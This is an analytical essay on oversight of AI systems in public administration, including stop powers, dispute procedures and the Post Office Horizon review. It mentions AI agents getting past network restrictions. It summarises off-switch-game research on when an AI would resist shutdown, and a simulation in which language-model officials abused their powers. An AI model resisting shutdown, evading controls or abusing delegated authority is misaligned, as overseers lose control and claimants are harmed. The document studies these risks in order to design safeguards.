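Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention the Roman tribunes, who could veto other officials' actions but could not govern. There is a good case for limiting a review body to the same role. If it orders the designer to average income over twelve months and extend the deadline for bank statements to ten days, and claimants complain about the new rules a year later, its members have to judge their own design and have a reason to conclude that it works. The authority can also tell claimants that the review body chose the rules.

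In 2021, Meta's Oversight Board refused to choose a penalty on Facebook's behalf. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol and asked the board to rule on the suspension. The board upheld it but objected to the indefinite length. It accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities and gave the company six months to decide on a penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

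But a body that can only stop the system may hesitate to use such a blunt power. If the authority restarts the system after a token repair, the body has to stop it again. By the third attempt, the authority is adjusting the system to whatever the members seem to want, so the members are steering it anyway, but less openly and more slowly than they would with a written order. Stopping the system isn't neutral either, since suspending refusals but not approvals makes the scheme more generous, at least for a while. Claimants may also need a specific repair more than a halt.

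The review body should have the power to enforce standards but not to choose them. It should be able to order the authority to follow the statute on back pay by 1 June and to pass a set of secret test cases, but it should leave the method to the designer. Parliament or the minister should decide how long claimants have to provide bank statements, but the body could stop the system from closing claims under the five-day rule until one of them publicly defends or changes the rule. If the body has to prescribe a repair in an emergency, an outside auditor should review that part of the system afterwards.

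### The off-switch game

A stop order also works only if the system can be stopped. An engineer can stop ordinary benefits software by revoking its access to the payment system. More capable agents may find ways around such controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they got past their network restrictions. This raises the question of when an AI system would have an incentive not to interfere with its off switch.

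Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot's objective is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a benefits system plans to recover money from a large group of households. The action is worth +60 with probability 0.7, if the households really were overpaid, and −100 with probability 0.3, if they weren't. The average values are:

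- Acting at once: 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm.
- Deferring to an overseer who errs at rate *e*: 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 60 − 0.3 × *e* × 100 = 42 − 72*e*.

Deferring is better than acting at once if 42 − 72*e* is greater than 12, which means *e* must be below 30/72, or about 0.42. Deferring can therefore be the better choice even when the overseer is fairly unreliable.

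This calculation assumes that the officer is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one. An officer who approves everything is wrong only 30% of the time, which is below 42%. But deferring to her is worth 12, the same as having no overseer, because she never blocks anything. An authority that reports only how often its officers are right could miss this problem.

The system's incentive to defer also depends on its confidence. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.95, acting at once is worth 52 and deferring is worth 57 − 62*e*, so deferring is now better only if the overseer's error rate, *e*, is below about 8%. A wrongly confident system therefore has little incentive to defer to a competent committee, even though people most need it to defer in that situation.

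The result mainly assumes that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that the human is at least somewhat rational. It also assumes that the robot's only goal is to serve the human's interests, and the example assumes no penalty for waiting. With a penalty of 5, the acceptable error rate would fall from 42% to about 35%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game by treating it as one of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value at the start and only the human learns it. The robot's best choice can then be calculated for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's behaviour as a signal of her preferences. It also restates the original game's weak point, that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is very sure what the human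 wants and knows that she is irrational.

Two other replies are more worrying for a review body. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that the robot's incentive to accept shutdown can disappear if designers make a mistake in programming its goals or uncertainty. Such mistakes are a major reason to want an off switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues showed that a robot with private information may do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. An AI administrator will often have such information, because it will have read far more of the file than the committee has.

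The game describes an ideal robot and is not evidence that today's language models weigh their options this way. A review body should therefore want a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as instructing the authority's bank to reject the system's payments.

The off-switch game may describe ministers better than software. A minister who is unsure that the system works, and who trusts the review body, has a reason to let that body shut the system down. Once the minister has promised voters that the system is a success, the body looks like a source of delay, so parliament should grant it the shutdown power before the system launches.

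### A simulation of AI officials

Some governments may eventually have AI agents supervise other AI agents. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether the structure of a government affects how often AI officials abuse their powers. In each simulation, one language model played every institution, such as the treasury, parliament and courts. A separate program passed messages between them and worked out the results of their actions.

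The paper used three invented structures with political labels, none of which represents a real country. The "communist" one had 21 institutions and a concentrated executive. The "socialist" one had 23, with an elected parliament, a planning commission and formal roles for labour organisations and cooperatives. The "federal" one had 28, with separate branches, an audit office and regulators. Six models completed a total of 180 runs, and a seventh checked the transcripts, split into 28,112 segments, for corruption and other abuses. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment contained serious enough abuse.

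| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the model, except when a model fails almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate ranged from 10% to 80% depending on the structure, but within the "socialist" structure, failure rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model. In simple averages of the table, the models differ by up to 57 percentage points and the structures by 21. They suggest that highly capable models can overwhelm any structure, but this doesn't fit the results well, because the small Qwen models failed more often than the more capable GPT-5 mini and Claude.

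Each percentage also rests on only 8 to 12 runs. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 44.5% for Claude's 10%, and 44.4% to 97.5% for its 80%. Larger governments may also have produced longer transcripts, with more chances for a segment to count as a failure. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82% of the judge model's flags, and the model had flagged 74% of the cases they considered corrupt. The paper says that simple safeguards, such as a charter that forbids bribes, reduce the risk in some settings, but it reports no results for them and marks every one as not run in its comparison table.

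In *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five societies of AI agents for 15 days, using different models but the same rules, roles and starting conditions. One society settled into stable, deliberative government, while another lost its entire population. Each society was run only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. Agents also behaved differently when they shared a society with other companies' models. A review body that approves one model in one structure therefore can't assume that the approval will hold if either changes.

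Claude failed more often in the "federal" structure than in the other two, even though that structure had the most formal checks. One possible reason is that the same model played the auditors, the judges and the officials they were supposed to check, so they may have shared blind spots. The simulation can't show whether this was the cause, because it never put a person or a different model in the audit office. An authority that plans to use AI agents could test that arrangement before launch and give the auditor a working power to stop the others.

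## When the evaluators and the designer disagree

A review body that finds a fault has to take it to the designer. The designer can best explain the fault, is usually the only one who can repair it, and has the most to lose if it is real. In the case of the cleaner with back pay, the engineer who wrote the income calculation could probably tell within an hour whether the system misread one bank statement or misreads every statement that includes back pay. But if she says it misreads them all, her company may have to pay for the repair and may lose the contract.

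The deploying authority often sides with the designer, because it has told thousands of people that their refusals were correct. In Albania the agency that built Diella also runs it, and prosecutors are investigating the agency's heads over other tenders. Reviewers have interests too, since a review body that reports no faults for three years may struggle to justify its budget.

### Four disputes

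An argument about a fault usually mixes four disputes, and each needs different evidence.

The parties may disagree about whether the system made an error. The designer might point out that the cleaner's bank labelled the deposit "transfer", not "back pay". They can test for an error by running the same file through the same version of the system and comparing the result with what the law requires.

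If the evaluators and the designer agree on the error, they may still disagree about whether it is isolated or systemic. To settle that, they need to count the similar cases, for example by searching for every refusal in which one deposit was more than double the claimant's usual pay. They should agree what "systemic" means before they count. An error that affects 1% of claimants isn't widespread, but if the software causes it, it will affect everyone in the same position.

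The dispute over whether an error breaches the specification or only defeats the system's purpose is partly about who pays to fix it. The designer normally has to repair a breach of the specification for free. If the system follows its specification but people give up because of a five-day deadline, the authority has to order a change and pay for it. So the designer has a reason to read the specification narrowly, and the authority has a reason to read it broadly.

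The parties should leave blame until last, because an engineer who expects lawyers to use her first answer against her will give a guarded one. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators can work this way because courts and police can still pursue the guilty separately. People harmed by a benefits system need that separate legal route too.

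### How the Post Office hired Second Sight

All four disputes arose at the British Post Office over Horizon, which was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu built and maintained it. Horizon recorded the sales, cash and stock in each branch and calculated how much money the branch should hold. When a branch held less than that, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran it. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters using faulty Horizon data, according to the BBC's *Post Office sabotaged Horizon probe, says investigator*. The case is evidence of how an organisation treats reviewers after it has used a computer's output to accuse people, but we can learn little from it about how an AI system fails.

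In 2012 a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot pressed the Post Office to accept an outside review. It agreed to Second Sight, a small firm whose two investigators, Ian Henderson and Ron Warmington, had investigated fraud for decades. Henderson (2024) states in *First Witness Statement of Ian Rutherford Henderson* that the terms promised them unrestricted access to documents, including legally privileged ones, and no limit on the work they judged necessary. Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, feared that the investigators would say whatever the Post Office wanted.

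Few safeguards backed the promises. Warmington told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the firm never had an initial letter of engagement. The MPs had interviewed the investigators, but the Post Office paid them because the Treasury would not. Warmington called it absurd for the main subject of an investigation to pay for it. In October 2012 the firm also agreed to keep privileged documents completely confidential and not to use them for any other purpose without the Post Office's written consent. The investigators could therefore read some of the most important files but needed permission to tell anyone what was in them.

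They planned to compare what went into Horizon with what came out, and did not examine its code. Neither was a software engineer, and Henderson estimated that a code review would take over six months and cost more than £500,000.

### Fujitsu's engineer and the Post Office's executives

Henderson worked for several weeks at a desk in the Post Office's legal department, where one of the first files he read concerned Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress. The Post Office's own investigator had written that he was "unable to find any evidence of theft", but prosecutors charged her with theft anyway. They agreed not to pursue that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and promised to repay the money. They refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

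In September 2012 Henderson met Gareth Jenkins, Fujitsu's lead engineer for Horizon. By Henderson's account, Jenkins said his team could connect to branch terminals remotely and enter keystrokes that looked exactly like the subpostmaster's own. If so, someone other than the subpostmaster could have entered the figures that prosecutors relied on. Two senior Post Office managers told Henderson firmly that he was mistaken and that audit reports had ruled this out. He thought the Post Office might sack his firm if he made an issue of it, so he set the question aside and looked for more evidence.

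The designer's engineer was more open than the organisation that used the system, but Henderson's recollections differ. In a 2018 statement he said Fujitsu used remote access "occasionally". In 2024 he said "routinely" and added the detail about keystrokes. He told the inquiry that he had left out some technical matters the first time. He was right on the main point. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely.

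A joint test might have settled this much earlier. The Post Office offered the investigators a demonstration branch at its London headquarters, where they could have asked Jenkins to insert a transaction while both sides watched, though the demonstration system may have differed from the live one. Henderson also accepts that he should probably have asked Jenkins to confirm his statement in writing. Second Sight's report of April 2015, 31 months after the meeting, concluded that Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to change branch records without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

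### The interim report and its best-known sentence

By the end of October 2012 the two men suspected that courts had wrongly convicted a significant number of subpostmasters. Their interim report of 8 July 2013 did not mention this suspicion. It said they had "so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems" with Horizon. It also described two defects, one that had affected 62 branches and another that had affected 14. The Post Office had told the two men about these defects only shortly before publication. When the second defect first appeared, in 2011, the Post Office seems to have asked branches to pay incorrect amounts.

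Henderson used "systemic" to mean affecting the whole system, but Bates took it to mean caused by the system, and in that sense the report had found two systemic problems. Bates saw a draft and warned the investigators that the Post Office would seize on the phrase. Warmington confirmed to the inquiry that the sentence rested on the four cases they had investigated most fully, one of which was still incomplete.

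The Post Office then used the finding against individuals. In its report on Hamilton's case, it argued that user error or fraud was the more likely cause of her shortfall, since nobody had identified a systemic error in Horizon. That doesn't follow. Suppose that in a network of 12,000 branches, 76 have a shortfall caused by a software fault and 100 have a shortfall caused by theft. The software works properly in more than 99% of branches, but it still causes 43% of the shortfalls.

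Ministers' officials relied on the same sentence. *Narrative and summary of the Second Sight report*, a government briefing written in the days before publication, mentioned both defects, with slightly different branch numbers, and noted that the report covered only four of 29 short case reviews. But the public statement it suggested omitted all of this and only welcomed the conclusion that there was no evidence of systemic problems. In the briefing, officials also complained that Second Sight had overstepped its remit by trying to reconcile former subpostmasters with the Post Office. They hoped that two MPs could attend the launch meeting to "moderate MP response".

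Warmington wishes they had explained how few cases the sentence rested on. Reviewers can make a summary harder to misuse by including the numbers. "We have examined four cases closely and know of two defects, which affected 76 branches" would have been just as short.

### Missing documents and the end of the contract

In August 2013 the Post Office set up a mediation scheme for subpostmasters, and Second Sight investigated the roughly 150 applications. The Post Office became less willing to hand over documents as the work went on. Second Sight's final report listed three kinds of documents that it had difficulty obtaining: complete legal files on prosecutions, the emails of Post Office staff based at Fujitsu's offices in 2008, and detailed records of suspense accounts, which hold money that a company can't yet match to a transaction.

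The Post Office had moved about £1.2 million from a suspense account into its profits over five years. Henderson suspected that some of this belonged to subpostmasters who had paid for losses that never happened. A lawyer for the Post Office drafted a reply saying that the sums did not affect branch accounts. Henderson concedes that this may be right, but he never received the records that could have shown it. In one internal email, a colleague wanted to avoid "giving anything if at all possible (less is more)".

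The Post Office also tried to take back a document it had already supplied. In March 2015 Second Sight's report on Hamilton's case quoted the investigator who had found no evidence of theft. When Hamilton asked for the original, the Post Office refused, citing legal privilege. It also demanded an explanation from Second Sight and produced a new version of its own case report that no longer listed the document.

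Henderson says the Post Office's acting head of legal had warned him that the company would sue him under his non-disclosure agreement if he said anything harmful to it, and that he couldn't afford the fees. In February 2015 he sent his concerns to a parliamentary committee, because parliamentary privilege gave his evidence some protection from a lawsuit.

The following month the Post Office closed the mediation scheme and ended Second Sight's appointment. It said it had agreed to mediate all the outstanding applications, so it no longer needed anyone to decide which ones qualified. It also invited the firm to go on helping applicants for some months. Henderson believes the firm was getting too close to the truth, particularly about the suspense accounts. In July 2015 the Post Office demanded that the investigators return all confidential documents and destroy their copies within seven days.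 It let them keep only a list of about 34,000 items.

Some of the Post Office's complaints were fair. Warmington agreed that the work was slow, though he blamed much of the delay on late documents, and he accepted that some remarks in the reports lacked evidence. Neither man claimed to be an expert in criminal law, but Warmington says he urged the Post Office in 2012 to consult an independent barrister about its prosecutions, and that its general counsel proposed a law firm he did not consider independent. Legal privilege is also a right, but the Post Office had promised the investigators access to privileged documents.

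The account of the threats depends largely on Henderson's memory, since he had only 64 documents when he wrote his statement. The emails and the two versions of the report on Hamilton are stronger evidence. The Post Office now says that it "did not listen to postmasters", and its chair, Nigel Railton, has apologised. In July 2025 the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, but instead "maintained the fiction" that its figures could always be trusted (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

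The dispute about blame is still open. Five volumes of the Post Office inquiry's findings remain unpublished. Williams (2026) explains in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he must first let the people he intends to criticise respond. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution.

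Henderson now thinks Second Sight should have reported directly to the Post Office's chair and non-executive directors. The firm met nobody from the board until after its dismissal. He also wants contractors to have the legal protection that employees get when they report wrongdoing.

### Axon's board and DeepMind Health's reviewers

Advisers who don't depend on a client's fees can speak more freely, but they may have no way to make the client listen except to resign. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to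 develop such drones for schools. Within days Axon had paused the project and nine members, most of the board, had resigned.

The board and the company disagreed about whether to build the product, not about an error in an existing one. The public outcry may have achieved what the vote had not, but the members who resigned could not use that form of protest again. When police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025, those former members could only object from outside.

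DeepMind Health's reviewers lost their role without publicly breaking with the company. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, appointed an unpaid panel in 2016 to examine its work with the National Health Service. DeepMind Health's main product then was Streams, an app that used a standard formula, not AI, to alert hospital staff to patients with possible kidney injury. The panel had a budget to commission its own audits and published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it asked how DeepMind would make money from health care and whether it could keep its promises if Google's parent company told it to do otherwise.

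Five months later, Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team. It said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. There is no evidence that Google did this to silence anyone, but a review panel that a company sets up voluntarily can disappear in an ordinary reorganisation. The contract for an AI administrator should require any new owner of the designer to give the review body the same access as before.

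### Tirole's model of collusion

The designer may also offer reviewers something in return for their silence. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) the French economist Jean Tirole modelled a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. For an AI administrator, parliament is the principal, a reviewer is the supervisor and the designer is the agent. The reviewer sometimes finds proof of a fault and sometimes finds nothing. She can't forge proof, but she can hide it, and parliament can't tell whether she has.

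Suppose exposure would cost the designer an amount *D*. The designer would spend up to *D* to keep an evaluator quiet, but she would get only a share *k* of that in value, because open bribes are dangerous and a consultancy or a future job is worth less to her than it costs the designer. She can therefore gain at most *kD* by keeping quiet, so honest reporting must be worth at least that much to her.

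If *D* is 10 million euros and *k* is 0.05, honest reporting has to be worth 500,000 euros. A fee of 200,000 euros a year gives her a reason to be honest only if she would lose it for hiding a fault. She would need to have two and a half years of fees at stake if parliament were certain to find out, and ten years of fees, or 2 million euros, if the chance were one in four.

Parliament can also reduce the temptation. If a ban on later jobs with the designer cuts *k* to 0.01, honesty needs to be worth only 100,000 euros to the reviewer. Heavier fines for faults increase the temptation, because doubling *D* doubles what the designer would pay for silence. A discount for confessing partly offsets this. If the designer can still confess at a cost of 2 million euros after the reviewer has found the fault, it won't spend more than that on her silence, so with *k* at 0.05 honesty again needs to be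 worth only 100,000 euros to her. With a second reviewer who has the same proof, the designer would have to buy silence from both, so honesty would need to be worth only 250,000 euros to each.

Parliament could pay a reviewer a bonus for every fault she reports, but this would reward exaggeration. The reviewer in Tirole's model can't invent evidence, whereas real findings often involve interpretation. A bonus is safer if Parliament pays it only after someone else has reproduced the fault.

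This simple version also leaves out threats and conscience. Second Sight could only lose money by being honest, since speaking out risked its contract and a lawsuit. It kept reporting anyway, although the fear of dismissal made Henderson hold back on remote access. Paying reviewers from a common fund removes the threat to their fees but not the hope of a job with the designer.

### The designer's case

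Designers often have good reason to object. A reviewer may test an old version, leave out a document that the live system would have requested, or misread the law. Henderson said in his statement that prosecutors had obtained a court's permission to withhold from one defendant a document about a Horizon defect. When the inquiry's lawyer said the inquiry had heard no evidence of this, Henderson accepted that he might have misunderstood another witness.

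Even careful reviewers raise many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a benefits system applies 200 rules, of which ten are faulty. The reviewers' tests catch 90% of the faulty rules and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. On average, they will flag nine faulty rules and 9.5 sound ones. A designer who disputes every finding would be right about half the time. If the reviewers publish before anyone has checked the findings, some people may stop applying for benefits because of a fault that doesn't exist.

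Reviewers can also leak secrets. They may see source code, security weaknesses, bank statements and the rules that identify suspected fraud, and some of them will later work for the designer's rivals. A designer that has spent years on a product may reasonably refuse to show it to reviewers who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement.

But designers can also use secrecy to hide faults. European law protects secret information as a trade secret if its secrecy gives it commercial value and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A new method of reading documents could well qualify for protection, but an unlawful income rule shouldn't, even if the designer would lose sales when customers heard about it.

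In 2017, a Texas judge allowed Houston teachers to take a due process claim to trial. They could lose their jobs partly because of scores from a private company's secret software, and they couldn't check whether the scores were right. The judge reasoned that the company could keep its secrets, but that the school district might have to stop using the scores for job decisions. An authority that wants to use a secret system should likewise have to choose between keeping it secret and using it for such decisions.

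The review body should therefore see everything, in a secure room if necessary, and publish its findings without the code. Its confidentiality agreement should cover code, security weaknesses and personal data. The agreement should state that reporting a fault or a suspected crime to parliament, a court or the police is not a breach, and it should not let the designer or the authority demand that evidence be destroyed.

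### A procedure for disputes

Before the system launches, the parties should agree on how to settle disputes, while neither side knows which rule will help it. The time limits below are suggestions for a benefits system.

| Step | Time limit | If a party misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the relevant versions, logs and messages | Same day | The third expert may assume that missing records support the other side |
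| Reproduce the fault together | 10 working days | The other side runs the test and records the result |
| Reply in writing | 15 working days | The review body publishes its finding without a reply |
| Third expert decides the facts | 28 days | Each side may ask a court to appoint a replacement |

For the joint replication, one of the designer's engineers and a reviewer run the disputed file on a copy of the system version that decided it. Both sign a record of what happened, including anything they disagree about. The authority's contract should cover the cost of the data. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu included only a limited number of transaction reports, and the Post Office sometimes refused to give subpostmasters data because of the extra charge.

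A system built on a language model may not repeat its mistake on demand. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, 20 attempts will miss it 36% of the time, and 50 attempts will miss it 8% of the time. The parties should agree on the number of runs in advance. The designer shouldn't treat a failure to reproduce the fault as proof that it never happened, especially if it appears in the original log.

The written reply should come from a named engineer and a named official and say which of the four disputes it addresses. The designer gets one round of factual corrections. After that, the review body prints any remaining objections alongside its finding. Without this limit, the designer can prolong the argument indefinitely. Some of Second Sight's case reports went through five or more drafts because the Post Office challenged almost every sentence.

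If the two sides still disagree, a third expert decides whether the error occurred and how many cases it affects. Both sides should choose a few candidates before any dispute arises, and neither should pay the expert directly. The expert should leave questions of law to a court, and questions of purpose to parliament or the minister. British construction law offers a model. An adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide a dispute between a builder and a client, and both must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator settles it. The comparison is weaker for benefits, because a builder can return money later, but a family that loses its flat when its benefits are wrongly stopped may not get it back.

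The procedure therefore also needs a rule for who decides cases during the dispute. An officer should decide the contested type of case from the original file if a wrong decision could do lasting harm, and the system should continue with everything else. If the system proposes 40 back-pay refusals a day, two officers could decide them at 20 minutes each. The authority should pay for the officers, which gives it a reason to settle the dispute quickly. The rule should lapse after 60 working days unless the third expert extends it, so that reviewers can't block the system's decisions by prolonging the dispute.

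The contested decisions will differ from one system to another. If the dispute is about how a system scored a tender, the authority should delay signing the contract. Under the rule, the Post Office would not have prosecuted anyone on Horizon's figures alone until the parties had settled whether Fujitsu could change them.

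## Deciding whether to suspend a failing system

A review body rarely knows for certain that a system is faulty when it has to decide whether to suspend it. The dispute procedure above could take about nine weeks, and the benefits system may go on refusing everyone with back pay while the body waits for the result. But if the body acts on suspicion, it may stop a system that works.

### How much suspicion is enough

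Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, here meaning that it unlawfully refuses a whole class of claims. Let *C* be the loss from continuing a faulty system until the next review, and *S* the loss from suspending a sound one. Continuing has an expected loss of *pC*, and suspending has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*S*. The body should therefore suspend the system when *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *C*).

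Suppose the next review is six months away. Suspending a sound system until then would cost 2 million euros in extra staff and late payments, while continuing a faulty one would cost 18 million in wrongly refused benefits and their consequences. The body should therefore suspend the system if *p*, the probability that it is faulty, exceeds 2/(2 + 18), or 10%. If *p* is 15%, the expected loss is 2.7 million euros from continuing and 1.7 million from suspending, so the body should suspend the system even though it is probably sound.

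Suspending a faulty system also costs money, because officers still have to decide the claims, so *C* should be the net loss. In this example, the fault causes 20 million euros of damage, and preventing it costs 2 million.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Suppose one in twenty similar systems has had a fault of this kind. Appeals officers then overturn six back-pay refusals in a week, which the reviewers judge to be eight times as likely with a faulty system as with a sound one. The odds of a fault rise from 1:19 to 8:19, so *p* is about 30%. If the evidence were only twice as likely with a faulty system, *p* would be 9.5%, just below the threshold. The reviewers therefore need to be fairly sure that the factor is more than about two, but they don't need to know whether it is six or ten.

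The threshold also depends on how soon the body can review the decision again. Suppose half of the 2 million euros is the one-off cost of bringing officers back, and the rest builds up over the six months. If the next review is only a week away, *S* is about 1.04 million and *C* about 0.69 million, so the threshold rises to 60%. A body that expects decisive evidence within a week can usually wait for it, provided the evidence will actually arrive and nobody will lose a home in the meantime.

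### Irreversible and concentrated harm

The calculation so far counts every euro equally, although the authority can repay arrears more easily than it can undo an eviction. If evictions account for 6 of the 18 million euros and the reviewers give them five times the weight, *C* rises to 42 million and the threshold falls to about 4.5%.

Suspension can cause irreversible harm as well. If officers take three weeks over payments that the system made in a day, some families will miss their rent and be evicted. The reviewers have to give those evictions the same weight when they estimate *S*, or they will always favour stopping.

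A total also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. A loss of 18 million euros could mean nine euros for each of two million claimants, or 9,000 euros for each of 2,000. The cleaner would need more than seven months to earn 9,000 euros. The review body could set a limit on how much any household may lose to a suspected fault, whatever the total. It should apply the limit only to errors that seem to have a common cause, because any large system will occasionally treat someone very badly, as the caseworkers before it did.

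### Suspending part of the system

The body can often avoid the hardest version of this choice by suspending only the decisions it doubts. If officers handle 40 back-pay refusals a day in place of the system, the cost over six months might be 100,000 euros instead of 2 million. If all the harm comes from those refusals, *C* rises to 19.9 million euros, which is the 20 million in damage prevented minus the 100,000 spent, and the threshold falls to 0.5%. A few odd appeals may then be enough to justify the partial suspension.

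Suspending only the affected cases works best when everyone can tell which ones they are. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded 171 aircraft, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). According to the Department of Transportation, the order covered only 737-9s with that type of plug, and each could fly again after an inspection. Airlines knew which of their aircraft had the plug.

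A benefits authority may find it harder to pick out the right cases. If it suspends only refusals where the applicant's bank statement mentions back pay, it will miss the cleaner whose bank labelled the deposit "transfer". A broader rule, such as suspending every refusal where one deposit was more than double the applicant's usual pay, would include her case but also send many sound decisions to officers.

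If the reviewers don't know which cases are affected, they can suspend all adverse decisions and let the system go on granting claims. They then have to count long delays as adverse decisions, since a system barred from refusing claims could leave them open instead. This approach doesn't work for tenders, because awarding a contract to one firm means refusing every other bidder.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

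Reviewers who monitor a live system check its results repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. Suppose they treat a result as alarming if a sound system would produce it only 5% of the time. If they check a fresh batch of cases every week, a sound system has a 93% chance of causing at least one false alarm within a year.

Pooling all the cases collected so far reduces the problem, because each look then shares most of its data with the one before, but it doesn't remove it. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% with one look to about 14% with five and about 19% with ten.

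Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a typical large trial, some patients receive a new drug and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial is still running. The sponsor and the trial's own doctors normally don't, because they might treat patients differently or stop enrolling them if they knew which group was doing better. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor usually makes the final decision.

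Many committees limit false alarms by using stopping boundaries that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979. The boundaries require very strong evidence early on and less as the data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, the first result must be so extreme that chance alone would produce it only about five times in a million. That probability threshold rises to about 0.1% at the second look, 0.8% at the third, 2.3% at the fourth and 4.1% at the last, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

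A review body shouldn't copy those numbers without thought. Researchers use them largely to avoid announcing too early that a drug works, and committees often accept weaker evidence when a drug seems to be harming people. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers stopped giving patients two heart-rhythm drugs in 1989 after 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Doctors had prescribed the drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A doctor who saw one heart patient die had little reason to suspect the treatment. An appeals officer who corrects one refusal may likewise not suspect the software.

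The secrecy of a trial is also hard to reproduce. When reviewers find that the authority wrongly refused the cleaner, they have to tell the authority, because she needs her money. They can still keep secret the running score and which cases they will review next, so that the designer can't prepare for those cases.

It would be a mistake to let a benefits authority decide whether to follow its review body's advice, as a drug trial's sponsor does with its committee. A drug company that ignores its committee still has to convince a regulator before it can sell the drug, but a benefits authority has already launched its system and may face no later test. If the law lets the review body suspend the system, the members who have seen the data should decide whether to do so.

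### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War that lets reviewers check the results after every case. Inspectors used it on military supplies. To apply it to a benefits system, reviewers first choose an acceptable error rate, say 2%, and an unacceptable one, say 6%. They also choose what risk of a wrong decision to accept, for example a 5% risk of suspending a system whose error rate is 2% and a 10% risk of letting one continue if its error rate is 6%.

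They then draw cases at random and keep a score, which starts at zero. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results so far would be if the error rate were 6% than if it were 2%.

- Each error adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10.
- Each correct decision adds ln(0.94/0.98), which is about −0.042.
- The body suspends if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.89.
- It lets the system continue if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25.

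If the fourth error occurs in case 40, the four errors add 4.394, without rounding, and the 36 correct decisions subtract 1.500. The score is 2.894, just above the boundary, so the body suspends the system. If the fourth error had come one case later, the score would have been 2.85 and the reviewers would have reviewed another case. With no errors, the score passes the lower boundary at case 55. It takes about 26 correct decisions to offset one error.

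The main advantage is speed. The test takes about 106 cases on average if the true error rate is 2%, and about 89 if it is 6%. A fixed-sample test with the same risks would need nearly 200. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing the 40 cases in the example takes about 13 hours.

The test only works if the reviewers draw cases at random and the system stays the same, so they have to start again after a new release. They also need a separate test for rare cases, such as those with back pay. If they start a new test every month, a system with a steady 2% error rate has a 46% chance of being falsely suspended within a year. Keeping that chance at 5% would raise the upper boundary to about 5.35, and the earliest the body could suspend the system would be at the fifth error instead of the third.

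The test's risks of 5% and 10% are conventional and don't match the 10% threshold for *p*. A score of 2.89 means the results are 18 times as likely with the bad error rate as with the good one. If the reviewers began with *p* at 5%, that score raises it to close to 50%. *p* would have passed 10% at a score of about 0.75, and a single early error is enough to raise the score above that.

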